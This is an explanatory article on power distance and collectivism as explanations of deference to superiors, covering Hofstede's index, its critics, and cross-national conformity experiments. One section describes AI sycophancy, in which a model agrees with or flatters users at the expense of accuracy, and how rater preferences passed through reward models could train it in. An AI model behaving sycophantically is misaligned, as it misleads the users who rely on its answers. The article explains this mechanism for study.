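# Power distance and cultural differences in deference to superiors' opinions

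## What power distance is and what counts as deferring to a superior

Power distance is how far the less powerful members of a society or organization expect and accept an unequal distribution of power. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede made the term famous by scoring countries on it, using surveys of IBM staff from the late 1960s and early 1970s. Managers and flight trainers have since used it to explain why people in some countries seem more willing than people elsewhere to go along with a boss or a captain. Going along with a superior can mean several kinds of behaviour with different causes, and one kind could be common in a country where another is rare.

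### One disagreement, five responses

Suppose a junior engineer reads the load calculation for a balcony and thinks her manager has allowed for too little snow. At the team meeting, the manager says the calculation is sound and asks for comments.

The engineer may change her mind because the manager has designed dozens of balconies and she has designed two, so the manager's confidence is some evidence that she has misread the tables. Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), called this informational influence, which means accepting what another person says "as evidence about reality". They contrasted it with normative influence, which means conforming to other people's expectations. The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other, since people can say things they disbelieve in order to fit in,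 and can also learn from an opponent they have no wish to please. By Deutsch and Gerard's account, if the engineer thinks nobody can estimate the snow on that site, including the manager, she has no reason to trust the manager's number over her own.

Or she may say "looks right to me" and go home still thinking it is wrong. This is opinion conformity, which means expressing agreement with a particular person, often a superior, to be liked or well judged. It is one form of ingratiation, or trying to get someone with power to like you, which also includes compliments and favours. Knowing the other person's view beforehand makes conforming easy. In *Social Influence*, a review of the field, Cialdini and Goldstein (2004) reported that when people must justify a decision to an audience whose opinion they know, they mostly shift toward that opinion, often to win approval.

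She may also say nothing. Organizational researchers call this "silence", and they call telling superiors about one's concerns, ideas or disagreement "voice". *International Differences in Employee Silence Motives*, by Knoll, Götz and colleagues, distinguishes four reasons for silence. The engineer might fear for her career, think that speaking up would change nothing, want to spare the manager embarrassment, or not want the extra work of redoing the calculation. In all four cases the manager hears no objection and may well assume that she agrees.

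Now suppose she does object, and the manager tells her to sign the calculation anyway. If she signs, she has obeyed, which means doing what an authority orders whether or not one agrees with it. In the best-known experiments on obedience, by the American psychologist Stanley Milgram, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Uzelac and Yang, in *Obedience to Authority*, a teaching chapter on that research, report that 65% of volunteers in the baseline version went on to the highest voltage. Many of them sweated and trembled, and many tried to help the victim by stressing the correct answers. People in that state are obeying the experimenter without sharing his opinion of what is harmless.

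Finally, the engineer may say the calculation is fine after four colleagues of her own grade have said so and the manager has kept quiet. This is conformity, which means moving one's stated answer toward that of a group, usually of peers.

Deference here means giving a person's stated view more weight, in what one says or believes, because of that person's rank. A change of mind and insincere agreement can both be deference, and so can silence, depending on the motive. The effect of rank can be hard to isolate. Cialdini and Goldstein distinguish authority based on expertise from authority based on a position in a hierarchy, a distinction that goes back to work on social power in the 1950s, but most managers have some of both. If an engineer gives weight to her manager's view but would give just as much to that of an equally experienced colleague with no title, she is sensibly trusting experience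 rather than deferring to rank. An experimenter can check this by holding expertise fixed and changing only the title, but researchers who survey employees about their actual bosses mostly can't separate the two.

### Where the two cultural ideas came from

Hofstede took the term power distance from Mauk Mulder, a Dutch social psychologist who studied relations between people at work. *Toward the Three-Level Power Distance Concept* (Stępień and Dudek, 2021) recounts that Mulder meant the degree of inequality in power between a weaker and a stronger individual in the same social system, which could widen or narrow as the two dealt with each other. Hofstede's first definition also described a pair. He defined power distance as the extent to which a boss can determine a subordinate's behaviour minus the extent to which the subordinate can determine the boss's. He added that the size of the gap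 both sides will accept depends largely on national culture. His second and better-known definition, the one at the head of this section, describes whole countries instead.

Mulder's concept was about how much inequality there is in a relationship, while Hofstede's is about how people regard inequality and applies to nations. Stępień and Dudek also point to the pairing of "expect" with "accept". On one reading, "expect" describes how people have seen power work and "accept" describes what they think is proper, and the two can differ within one person. An engineer who expects her manager to overrule her and resents it will probably keep quiet out of resignation. One who thinks a manager ought to have the last word may also keep quiet, but without feeling she has lost anything, and she might sincerely agree.

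Individualism and collectivism describe how far people put their own goals ahead of their group's, or the reverse. Hofstede used labels that the American psychologist Harry Triandis had already been using, according to the Geert Hofstede online exhibition. *The 6D model of national culture*, a page on Hofstede's website, compares people in an individualistic society to atoms flying about in a gas, and those in a collectivist one to atoms fixed in a crystal. Collectivism is in principle separate from accepting one's rank, since a person can be deeply loyal to a family or work team whose members treat each other as equals. Readers can easily confuse the two, because the same page describes collectivism as knowing one's place in life, which sounds much like accepting one's rank.

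Hofstede used both ideas to compare countries, and in *National Cultures, Organizational Cultures, and the Role of Management* (2011) he warned against confusing comparisons between countries with comparisons at other levels. He had first tried to analyse the IBM answers person by person, but eventually found that they made much more sense as country averages. He argued that the dimensions that distinguish societies are completely different from those that distinguish individuals. At the country level, the power distance index is a score on a scale from roughly 0 to 100. At the individual level, power distance orientation is a person's own acceptance of unequal power, which researchers measure by questionnaire.

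The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Voice and Power Distance* summarizes two surveys by Botero and Van Dyne (2009), of 109 people in the United States and 138 in Colombia. In both countries, people with lower power distance spoke up more. These results compare people within each country, so they don't show whether Colombians speak up less than Americans do.

### Why rank or group might produce deference

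Researchers have proposed several ways culture could lead to deference, and Knoll and colleagues review most of them before turning to their own survey. The most direct is acceptance of rank. People who regard the powerful as superior and take their own place in the hierarchy for granted leave judgement to leaders and stay loyal to them. Knoll and colleagues cite a survey of 47 nations in which people from high power distance cultures relied more on superiors and formal rules to decide how to handle events at work. From this they predicted that people in such cultures would stay silent more often, both out of resignation and to protect the boss. They also predicted more self-interested silence, because someone who thinks the status quo can't change will see little point in the trouble of challenging it.

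Researchers disagree about whether fear explains deference to superiors. In Hofstede's account, people in high power distance cultures are afraid to raise concerns with those above them. GLOBE, a later research programme that scored societies on nine dimensions of culture, left fear out of its version of power distance. Knoll and colleagues sided with GLOBE and predicted that power distance would not be linked to staying silent out of fear, reasoning that people who accept a hierarchy have little reason to fear it. Two earlier studies of individuals had found no substantial link. Knoll and colleagues' reasoning seems a bit too neat, since a person can think it right for a boss to be strict and still dread the boss's temper, but it does give a testable prediction.

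Unlike both of these, trust in the superior's competence changes the subordinate's own opinion. Knoll and colleagues mention a proposal that people in high power distance cultures are more inclined to trust others for their capability and predictability. If so, they may assume that whoever holds a senior post has earned it, and the engineer who assumes this will change her mind about the snow.

Concern for harmony and face is part of collectivism. Face is the worth a person has in other people's eyes, and in societies that value it highly, people protect each other's face as well as their own. Contradicting the manager in a meeting embarrasses both of them and everyone watching. Contradicting a colleague has the same effect, so this motive doesn't depend on rank. Knoll and colleagues expected collectivism to be associated with more silence out of resignation and to protect others, and with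 less selfish silence. They expected no more silence out of fear, because members of a close group can count on one another not to shame them.

Privacy helps to tell these routes apart. Agreement that comes from fear or concern for face should shrink when answers are anonymous, while agreement that comes from trust in the boss's competence should remain. Deutsch and Gerard ran a similar test with peers, in which students in New York judged the lengths of lines after three other people had given answers that were plainly wrong 24 times. Students followed the wrong answer about 7.1 times on average when face to face, and 5.9 times when they sat behind partitions and pressed buttons. Some didn't realize that their answers were anonymous, so the true effect of privacy may be larger.

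Power distance should matter most when the other party outranks the speaker, and collectivism when the other party is the speaker's own group. The same experiment gives some support to the second prediction. Deutsch and Gerard told one set of students behind the partitions that they were a team, and that the five most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. These students followed the wrong answer 12.5 times on average, more than twice as often as students who had heard nothing about teams, even though each error hurt the team's chances. Seven of the 15 mentioned, unprompted, a feeling of obligation to the others. The participants were all students at one American university, with no boss in the room, so the experiment shows the influence of a group but not whether that influence is stronger in collectivist countries.

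Put side by side, the predictions look like this, with each entry describing how much more people should yield than people in a country at the other end of the scale:

| The other party | In a high power distance country | In a collectivist country |
|---|---|---|
| One's own manager | More | More |
| A senior official from outside one's group | More | About the same |
| Teammates of equal rank | About the same | More |
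| Strangers of equal rank | About the same | About the same |

The top row is hard to interpret because an employee's own manager is both a superior and a member of the group. A finding that people in some country defer to their managers therefore fits either explanation. Most workplace research deals with this case.

### Sycophancy, raters and reward models

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or give way to a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) compare it with human flattery and find that the outward behaviour is similar but the causes differ. A human flatterer wants something from the target, while a model's agreeableness comes from its training data and the objectives its developers set. They also note that the usual ranks are reversed, because the assistant provides a service to the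 user. On this view, the user is in the position of a manager, and what matters is how much agreement people expect from a subordinate. But users may also treat the system as an expert, and might then defer to it.

Developers train or test AI models using the judgments of raters, people who compare or score the models' answers. A rater might see two replies to a user who has a fact wrong, one that corrects the error plainly and one that only hints at it. If raters who grew up with steep hierarchies prefer gentler correction from a system that is there to serve, their cultural habits could enter the training data without anyone intending it.

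Developers train a second model, called a reward model, on raters' choices to predict which answer the raters would prefer. They then use its predictions to train the assistant on far more answers than people could read. If a few hundred raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, the assistant could learn to agree habitually with users, including those in countries where none of the raters have lived.

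### What each kind of evidence can show

Country scores measure how far people in each country report accepting unequal power, on average, so researchers can't use them to predict whether a particular engineer will defer to a superior. In experiments such as the line-judging studies that Solomon Asch began in the 1950s, researchers record what people actually say under pressure from a majority of their peers. These experiments are relevant to collectivism but hardly to power distance, because the peers have no authority.

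Experiments with an authority figure suit the question best because the experimenter can vary rank alone and then ask participants for their private opinions, but such experiments are scarce. Cialdini and Goldstein noted that few studies of obedience both use an experimental design and measure what people do, probably because of ethical limits on what researchers may put volunteers through.

Workplace surveys concern real bosses and real consequences, but they rely on what people remember and are willing to admit. They also may not distinguish bosses from peers. Knoll and colleagues, for example, asked 8,222 employees in 33 countries to think of occasions when "colleagues or supervisors" had acted wrongly, and then to rate how often they had stayed silent for each of several reasons. Surveys of ingratiation come closer to measuring deliberate agreement with a superior, but few people like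 to admit to that either. Answers in both kinds of survey can also reflect response style, such as a habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content, and response style may vary by country.

In aviation, researchers can study crashes, an undisputed outcome that doesn't depend on how crews answer a questionnaire. But crashes are rare, and airlines in different countries differ in their aircraft, airports and training as well as in how first officers talk to captains.

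A language model's behaviour in a given language reflects its training as well as the language, so testing models in several languages gives weak evidence about how speakers of those languages treat their bosses. Data from raters are the most relevant to the practical question because they record which answers people choose when one agrees and another objects. These data are also limited, since someone who would never contradict a manager may be quite happy to be contradicted by a machine.

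## How countries are scored, and what a score can predict

The IBM surveys behind Hofstede's scores ran from 1967 to 1973 in 72 countries, mainly to give managers and employees feedback on their own workplaces. Hofstede (2006) recounts in *What did GLOBE really measure?* that he later searched the answers for questions whose averages were correlated across countries, and built the power distance index from three questions about bosses.

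### Three questions about bosses

For one question, employees said how often, in their experience, people were afraid to disagree with their managers. Hofstede used only non-managers' answers to this question. For the other two, employees read short descriptions of four types of manager, then picked the one most like their own boss and the one they would most like to work for.

Let F be a country's average answer to the fear question, on a scale from 1 (very frequently) to 5 (very seldom). Let P be the percentage who described their boss as autocratic or paternalistic, and C the percentage who would prefer a consultative boss, meaning one who asks for opinions before deciding. Hofstede's formula is then:

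PDI = 135 − 25F + P − C

A country where F is 3 and both percentages are 50 scores 60. If employees there reported fear a bit more often, so that F fell to 2.6, the score would rise to 70. The constant 135 just brings most countries' scores into the range from 0 to 100. Oddly, employees who want a boss to follow the majority vote raise the index as much as those who want an autocrat, because neither group chose the consultative boss.

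Hofstede compared matched groups from the same seven occupations, two managerial and five not. Otherwise a branch full of engineers might have looked different from a branch full of clerks merely because of their jobs. Some of the resulting scores are:

| Country | Power distance index |
|---|---|
| Malaysia | 104 |
| Mexico | 81 |
| France | 68 |
| United States | 40 |
| Britain | 35 |
| New Zealand | 22 |

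Power distance scores can exceed 100. The *Dimension data matrix*, the data page of Hofstede's website, gives 104 for both Malaysia and Slovakia, and offers a second file that caps both at 100 for researchers who need that limit. The Culture Factor, the consultancy that publishes the current scores, describes any score above 50 as high, but its *Frequently asked questions* also say that a score is meaningful only in comparison with another country's.

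The fear question makes it harder to use the index to explain deference. The publisher EBSCO, in an overview of the index, describes this question as the most central to the concept. *Breaking the silence culture* (Huang, Van de Vliert and Van der Vegt, 2005) used Hofstede's power distance to explain why employees in some countries withhold their opinions. But the index is already partly based on reports of how afraid people are to disagree with managers. If employees keep quiet in the countries where IBM staff reported fear, that partly just shows that two surveys about reluctance to disagree gave similar results.

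The overlap is substantial, since moving F from one end of its scale to the other changes the index by 100 points, as much as either percentage can. Such a finding still has some value, because agreement between different employees, in different firms and decades apart, at least suggests that the difference between the countries is real and lasting. But it can't show that accepting hierarchy causes the silence. A researcher could get closer to showing that by dropping the fear question and testing whether the two questions about types of boss still predict silence.

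### Other ways of measuring it

Hofstede's definition combines what people expect with what they accept. The GLOBE researchers asked separately about something close to each, surveying about 17,000 managers in 951 local organizations across 62 societies between 1994 and 1997. The managers rated their society as it is, which GLOBE calls "practices", and as it should be, which GLOBE calls "values". One power distance question is whether followers are expected to obey their leaders without question or to question them when they disagree.

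Hofstede reports that GLOBE's practice and value scores for power distance have a correlation of −0.43 across societies, so in societies where managers saw more inequality of power, they tended to want less of it. Hofstede's own index has a correlation of 0.57 with the practice scores and about zero with the value scores, so it seems to measure how steep people think their hierarchies are rather than how steep they think hierarchies should be. This casts some doubt on the idea that people in high-scoring countries defer because they believe in rank.

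Hofstede replied that GLOBE's "should be" questions measure only what people call desirable for everyone, which can differ from what they desire for themselves. The IBM answers contained a similar contradiction. In countries where more employees wanted a directive boss for themselves, more of them also agreed that employees in industry should have a bigger part in management's decisions. Hofstede thought that agreeing with this general statement partly made up for what people put up with in practice. His distinction is reasonable, but only one of his three questions is about what employees want for themselves.

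Hofstede also criticised GLOBE's practice scores. He argued that most managers have no basis for comparing their society with others, and that asking leaders about leadership is like asking a producer about the quality of the product. When he reanalysed GLOBE's data question by question, the practice questions on power distance didn't cluster together. He was defending his own model, but his point about managers seems fair, since they probably see a hierarchy as gentler than their subordinates do. Knoll and colleagues nonetheless chose GLOBE's practice scores for their study of silence, partly because the data are more recent than IBM's. That choice avoids Hofstede's question about fear but not the circularity, because asking whether people obey leaders without question is still very close to asking whether they stay silent.

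The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz asked students in 54 countries and schoolteachers in 56 to rate how important various values were as guiding principles in their lives. His "hierarchy" dimension combines values such as authority, social power and humility, and its opposite is egalitarianism. His questions don't mention bosses, fear or disagreement, so a link between his hierarchy scores and silence would be less circular than one that used Hofstede's index. The rankings also differ. Hofstede puts Italy (50) above the United States (40), while Schwartz's hierarchy scores put Italy near the bottom and well below the United States. This may be because students and teachers differ from IBM staff, but it's also possible for people to dislike authority as a principle and still have autocratic bosses.

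Power distance orientation has its own questionnaires. McGraw Hill's *What is your level of power distance?*, a self-test for management students, contrasts employees who are comfortable taking commands without debate with those who expect equal status with their manager. Many workplace researchers still use a scale that Dorfman and Howell published in 1988, in which people rate statements, for example that employees should not disagree with management decisions. The circularity is even plainer here, because someone who agrees with that statement has more or less said that they would keep quiet. The statements on these scales are mostly about what managers and employees should do. In that respect the scales resemble GLOBE's values, which are unrelated to Hofstede's index across countries, so there is little reason to treat a person's orientation score as a small-scale version of their country's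 score.

### One company, fifty years ago

Brendan McSweeney, a British management scholar, published the best-known criticism of Hofstede's scores in 2002. He argued that a survey of one company's staff can reveal a national culture only if everyone in the nation shares it, which is what Hofstede needed to show. He also thought Hofstede had read far too much into questionnaire answers and had treated national culture as the only cause of what people in a country do.

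Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, replied that he had measured differences between cultures, not whole cultures. Any equivalent samples will do for that purpose, and staff in the same jobs at the same company are unusually well matched. He denied treating culture as the only cause, and said that economic or political factors often explain more. He also cited a survey from the early 1970s, in which he gave some of the IBM questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries at a business school in Lausanne. None of them worked for IBM and all answered in English, yet the main differences between countries appeared again, so translation could not have produced them. By 2001 he had counted more than 400 significant correlations between his scores and other data, and described four large replications, one of them among airline pilots.

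The argument from matched samples works if IBM employees were unusual in the same way everywhere, which is doubtful. In 1970, a job with an American computer company was probably a good but fairly ordinary career in Chicago and a much rarer privilege in Karachi. Sampling may also have affected the United States' published score for individualism, which fell sharply in a 2023 update. The Culture Factor says one reason may be that the original IBM sample was mostly white, while the newer survey matched the census. The evidence from outside IBM is a better reply, although Hofstede conceded that different replications confirm different dimensions.

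The age of the scores is a separate problem. Hofstede argued that the dimensions have roots going back centuries, and said he had kept only questions whose results were stable across two rounds of the IBM survey. But stability over about four years is weak evidence that a ranking will hold for the next fifty. The 2023 update replaced the scores for individualism and long-term orientation but not those for power distance, so anyone who compares a country's power distance with its individualism on that site may be comparing answers given decades apart.

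Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, used answers from 22,863 people in 57 countries to test whether Hofstede's newest questionnaire still yields his scores. It measures power distance with four questions, about fear of contradicting a boss or teacher, the importance of having a boss one can respect, the importance of being consulted, and whether organizations should avoid giving anyone two bosses. Researchers use a statistic called Cronbach's alpha to check whether answers to such questions rise and fall together, and usually want at least 0.7. Hofstede's original three questions had reached 0.84 across countries. The new four scored −0.71, so countries high on some of them tended to be low on others.

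The resulting country scores had a correlation of only 0.17 with the official ones. The fear question, which bears most directly on deference, had a correlation of 0.14 on its own, so it was little use for recovering the official ranking. The question about two bosses had the highest correlation, 0.54, but it has no obvious connection with deference.

Nearly four fifths of those respondents were students, which may explain part of the failure. Many students have never had a boss, and students in different countries may be more alike than other people in those countries are. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, make the second point about another project, which repeated 28 psychology studies in 36 countries and found little difference between Western and other samples. That project's participants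 came mostly from universities and an online work platform, and higher education may make people similar across borders.

Other evidence gives the old scores more support. Gerlach and Eriksson summarize a meta-analysis by Taras and colleagues (2012), who found that replications had matched Hofstede's original differences fairly closely, but that the match had weakened over time. Cultures may have changed, or researchers may have changed their questionnaires. For *Re-Examining The Validity of Hofstede's Power Distance Dimension*, Yi surveyed 2,000 members of organizations in Mexico, France, Britain and New Zealand, and found that the differences persist but are smaller than the original rankings suggest. The original index has Mexico 59 points above New Zealand. Mexican employees probably still report more power distance than New Zealanders on average, but the gap may no longer be that wide.

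### Individualism and wealth

Countries that score high on power distance mostly score low on individualism, with a correlation of about −0.7 across Hofstede's original countries. Richer countries tend to score higher on individualism and lower on power distance. When Hofstede controlled for national wealth, the correlation between the two dimensions almost disappeared. He concluded that they are separate dimensions with a shared economic cause, and that differences economic factors can explain don't need a cultural explanation as well.

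Hofstede's reanalysis of GLOBE shows how closely power distance is tied to national wealth. He reduced GLOBE's 18 scores for each country to five underlying factors. One factor correlated at 0.75 with national wealth and −0.66 with his own power distance index, even though it included neither of GLOBE's power distance scores. A behaviour that correlates with Hofstede's index may therefore be an effect of poverty, schooling or weak labour law, any of which could make it riskier to contradict a boss.

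Researchers usually correct for differences in wealth between countries. But if growing richer makes people less willing to accept hierarchy, and this in turn makes them speak up more, the correction also removes part of the effect of power distance. If a result disappears after the correction, it is therefore unclear whether power distance had an effect. A result that remains is more convincing. Most of these studies also include only a few dozen countries, which is too few to separate several causes that vary together.

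Michael Minkov, who wrote a book with Hofstede, analyzed a survey of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries, along with older data, in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* (2017). He concluded that power distance looks like one facet of individualism and collectivism rather than a separate dimension. Minkov and Kaasa stayed close to Hofstede's work-related questions in *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach* (2021). They again found individualism, but could not find uncertainty avoidance or masculinity, two of Hofstede's other dimensions.

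If Minkov is right, it makes little sense to ask whether power distance or collectivism explains why employees agree with their bosses more in some countries than in others. Hofstede's wealth adjustment suggests that the two can vary separately. In either case, the most useful countries for telling them apart are those that combine high power distance with individualism, or low power distance with collectivism. In Hofstede's original scores, France is high on both power distance (68) and individualism (71), and Costa Rica is low on both (35 and 15). French employees should defer to their bosses more than Costa Ricans do if acceptance of rank drives deference, and less if loyalty to the group drives it.

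### From a country's average to one person

Even if a country's score is accurate and up to date, readers can wrongly assume that a relation between countries also holds between the people in them. Hofstede warned against this mistake, which social scientists call the ecological fallacy, and his own index is an example of how it can mislead. Countries where many employees preferred a certain type of boss were also countries where many reported fear of disagreeing, but among individual employees, the answers to the index's three questions were unrelated.

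An invented example shows how this can happen. In each of three countries, 100 employees say whether they would prefer a directive boss and whether they are afraid to disagree with their current boss.

| Country | Prefer a directive boss | Afraid to disagree | Afraid, among those who prefer a directive boss | Afraid, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 20 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 18 of 80 (23%) |
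| Y | 40 | 40 | 10 of 40 (25%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Z | 60 | 60 | 30 of 60 (50%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

Preference for a directive boss and fear rise together perfectly across the three countries, even though the employees who prefer a directive boss are the less fearful ones within each country. This could easily happen if bosses in Z are harsher, which frightens everyone more, but people who like firm direction mind it less than their colleagues do. Someone who saw only the country figures would probably conclude that people who like directive bosses are afraid of them, and would be wrong in all three countries.

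Inferring differences between countries from differences between individuals is also a fallacy. Even if employees who accept hierarchy speak up less than their colleagues in every country, employees in a country with more such people won't necessarily speak up less overall, because its firms might have better ways of collecting complaints.

People within a country also differ far more than country averages do. In a later meta-analysis of studies that used Hofstede's dimensions, Taras and colleagues estimated that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries and about 20% between them. Some of the 80% must be noise, because a person's careless answers add to the variation within a country but largely cancel out in its average. Taken at face value, though, the estimate means that the standard deviation of country averages is half that of individuals within a country (the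 square root of 20/80). The averages of two countries picked at random would then typically differ by a little over half the within-country standard deviation.

Two imaginary countries can illustrate a difference of half a standard deviation. On a questionnaire about power distance orientation, the average is 50 in country A and 55 in country B, and individual scores in both countries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. About 69% of people in B score above A's average, compared with 50% of people in A. The two curves share about 80% of their area. If one person is picked at random from each country, the person from A will be more accepting of hierarchy about 36% of the time. Someone guessing a person's country from their score alone would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

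The difference is larger at the extremes. About 7% of people in A score above 65, compared with 16% in B. If only people with scores that high stay silent when they spot a serious mistake, a firm with thousands of employees in each country would have more than twice as many who stay silent in B as in A. But a manager in B with one junior engineer could still expect the engineer to speak up, at odds of about five to one.

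## Experiments on conformity to a group of peers

Country scores summarize questionnaire answers, and people don't always act in line with what they say. Conformity experiments record behaviour instead. Psychologists have run one such experiment, Solomon Asch's line-judging task, in enough countries to compare the results with the scores.

### The line-judging task

A volunteer joins a small group for what the experimenter calls a vision test. The experimenter shows them one line beside three others of different lengths, and each person in turn says aloud which of the three matches the first. Everyone except the volunteer is a confederate, who works for the experimenter and answers from a script. On some trials the confederates all give the right answer, which helps to avoid suspicion. On the rest, known as critical trials, they all name the same wrong line. The volunteer answers last or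 next to last, and has to either agree with the group or contradict it.

Asch's main version had 18 trials. In 12 of them, the critical trials, the confederates chose a line that was wrong by 0.75 to 1.75 inches (about 2 to 4.5 cm). People who do the task alone make almost no mistakes, so the group caused nearly every error on the critical trials. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 participants, all male students, gave wrong answers on 36.8% of critical trials. About three quarters of them went along with the group at least once. *Conformity*, a teaching chapter by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, reports that the error rate fell to 5% when one confederate gave the right answers.

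Many later researchers used a cheaper method that the American psychologist Richard Crutchfield introduced in 1955. It needs no confederates, because participants sit in separate booths and see answers that they believe are one another's but that the experimenter has made up.

### 133 experiments in 17 countries

Early comparisons between countries gave contradictory results. Researchers reported more conformity than Asch had found in Zimbabwe, Ghana and Fiji, less in Germany, and about the same in Brazil, Lebanon and Hong Kong. Most had only compared their own figure with one of Asch's, which had a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Many had also changed the lines, the size of the group or how well its members knew each other.

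*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies and can adjust for differences between them. It includes only experiments in which one adult judged the lengths of lines while facing a unanimous majority of at least two people. Bond and Smith found 133 of these, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. Of the experiments, 97 were done in the United States, ten in Britain, five in Japan, four in Belgium, three in Brazil, and two each in France and Fiji. Canada, the Netherlands, Germany, Portugal, Hong Kong, Kuwait, Lebanon, Ghana, Zaire and Zimbabwe had one each.

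For each experiment they calculated an effect size, d, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

d = (average errors under group pressure − average errors alone) ÷ standard deviation of errors under group pressure

The average d across the 133 experiments was 0.92 when Bond and Smith gave more weight to the more precise ones. An experiment would have this d if participants made 3.5 errors on average in 12 critical trials, with a standard deviation of 3.8, and people working alone made none (3.5 ÷ 3.8 = 0.92). Across the experiments, participants made errors on 29% of critical trials on average, with a range from 0% to 60%. In the experiments that used Asch's exact lines and live confederates, the average was 25%, well below Asch's own figure.

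Conformity in the United States has declined since the 1950s. After adjusting for other features of the experiments, Bond and Smith estimated that d fell by 0.008 a year, or about 0.3 over four decades. Without the adjustments, the decline was half as steep and not statistically significant, so the evidence is not conclusive. Knud Larsen had suggested that conformity dipped during the student protests of the Vietnam era and then recovered, but the combined data did not show this pattern.

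Bond and Smith then added each country's individualism score to their model, and found that conformity fell as individualism rose. The coefficient was −0.007, meaning that d was 0.007 lower for each extra point on Hofstede's scale. For two countries 60 points apart, slightly more than the gap between France (71) and Costa Rica (15), the calculation is:

60 × 0.007 = 0.42

The model therefore predicts that d will be 0.42 higher in the more collectivist country if the experiments are otherwise alike. With the standard deviation of 3.8 errors from the example above, this would be about 1.6 extra wrong answers in 12 critical trials. This difference is fairly large. For comparison, American women had an average d of 1.04 and American men 0.85.

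When Bond and Smith didn't adjust for other variables, the coefficient for individualism was −0.004, so the same 60-point gap predicts a difference of only 0.24, or about 0.9 extra wrong answers. The adjusted figure is probably larger because experiments in individualist countries tended to be older, and conformity was higher in earlier years. The unadjusted figure compares American students of the 1950s with students elsewhere in the 1970s and 1980s, which makes the United States look more conformist than it should.

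### Power distance was not related to conformity

Hofstede's power distance index was not significantly related to conformity in these experiments, and Bond and Smith had not expected it to be. They had predicted an effect of individualism because the task sets a person against a group. They tested several other cultural measures as well, from Hofstede, from Shalom Schwartz's survey of values, and from a survey of employees by the Dutch management consultant Fons Trompenaars:

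| A country's score on | Conformity where the score was higher |
|---|---|
| Individualism (Hofstede) | Lower |
| Autonomy in feelings and in ideas (Schwartz) | Lower |
| Collectivism (Trompenaars) | Higher |
| Status by ascription (Trompenaars) | Higher |
| **Power distance (Hofstede)** | **No significant relation** |
| **Hierarchy (Schwartz)** | **No significant relation** |

Popular accounts tend to leave out the last two rows, perhaps because Bond and Smith put them in footnotes. Adetula and colleagues, for example, describe the finding on collectivism but not the one on power distance. They recommend running Asch's experiment in sub-Saharan Africa to learn about social influence in "collectivist and high power distance cultures", which could lead a reader to think that earlier studies had found similar results for both.

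The absence of a significant relation doesn't rule out a small effect of power distance. Bond and Smith published no coefficient for it and did not specify whether they had tested it alone or alongside individualism. Adding power distance and Hofstede's two remaining dimensions to the model raised the correlation between predicted and actual effect sizes from 0.42 to 0.47, which they did not consider an appreciable improvement. Still, the absence of a relation is some evidence against an important effect, because power distance usually goes together with collectivism and could easily have looked important for that reason alone. The result for Schwartz's hierarchy score also supports this interpretation.

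Of the measures related to rank, only Trompenaars's predicted conformity. His respondents indicated whether people should gain status through achievement or through their place in an existing hierarchy, which he called ascription. Conformity was higher in countries that favoured ascription, even after Bond and Smith adjusted for his measure of collectivism.

This result is weak evidence that respect for inherited or official rank makes people more compliant in general, including with peers, because countries that favour achievement also tend to be individualist. Trompenaars's measure had a correlation of 0.62 with Hofstede's individualism score and 0.84 with Schwartz's "affective autonomy", which covers pleasure and an exciting life. When Bond and Smith put all three surveys into one model, it predicted conformity hardly any better than Schwartz's autonomy and conservatism scores did alone.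 Ascription therefore seems to be partly another measure of individualism.

### Why peers cannot stand in for a boss

Even a precise estimate of zero for power distance would be little evidence about deference to superiors, because the group in the Asch task doesn't include a superior. For example, people in two countries might both give in to their peers on 30% of critical trials, but agree with a manager who named the wrong line 80% of the time in one country and 30% in the other. The Asch task would give identical results in both countries.

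The experimenter is the only person in the room with any authority, and has asked for accurate answers. Someone who takes that request seriously because of who made it might resist the group more than others do. A Dutch experiment by Bolderdijk and Cornelissen shows that an experimenter can have this kind of influence. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) reports that vegetarians and vegans in it avoided signing a petition for vegan food when everyone else had refused, but signed if the experimenter had expressed approval of vegan food.

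The task also leaves little room for sincere deference. Anyone with normal eyesight can see the right answer, so most people who conform are saying something they don't believe. Sincere deference could be common in a country where people trust their bosses' competence, even if students there never misreported the length of a line.

Two of the studies in the meta-analysis varied the confederates' rank. Long had employees judge lines with confederates who were their superiors, subordinates or peers. Schuman presented the confederates to patients and technicians as patients, technicians or physicians. Bond and Smith found that rank made a negligible difference in both studies and averaged the results across ranks. Both studies were doctoral projects at American universities, so they can't show whether rank matters more in other countries. There is also no clear reason why a physician's opinion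 about the length of a line should count for more than a patient's.

Power might affect conformity even among equals. In experiments by Galinsky and colleagues, which Capuano and Chekroun include in their review, American students who had been made to feel powerful were more resistant to a majority. If ordinary people in countries with steep hierarchies more often feel powerless, they might give way more readily to anyone, including their peers. Bond and Smith's results show no sign of this, but their participants were mostly university students, who may not feel especially powerless anywhere.

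An older comparison also suggests that conformity to peers doesn't simply follow power distance. In 1961, Milgram reported that Norwegian students conformed more than French students in a task similar to Asch's that used sounds instead of lines. The two countries are about equally individualist on Hofstede's scales, but France scores 68 on power distance and Norway only 31. These are just two groups of students, and many other differences between them could explain the result.

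### How secure is the link with collectivism?

The finding on individualism depends on data from few countries. Only 36 of the 133 experiments took place outside the United States, and only 17 outside both the United States and Europe. The 97 American experiments all have the same individualism score, so together they provide a very good estimate of conformity in just one country. But the statistical tests treated each experiment as a separate observation, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

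A single experiment can also strongly influence the results. The largest effect, a d of 3.20, came from a sample of Indians living in Fiji. Hofstede's original data had no score for this group, so Bond and Smith used India's. They gave Kuwait and Lebanon a single score for the Arab countries, and left Zaire and Zimbabwe out of this part of the analysis because Hofstede had no score for either.

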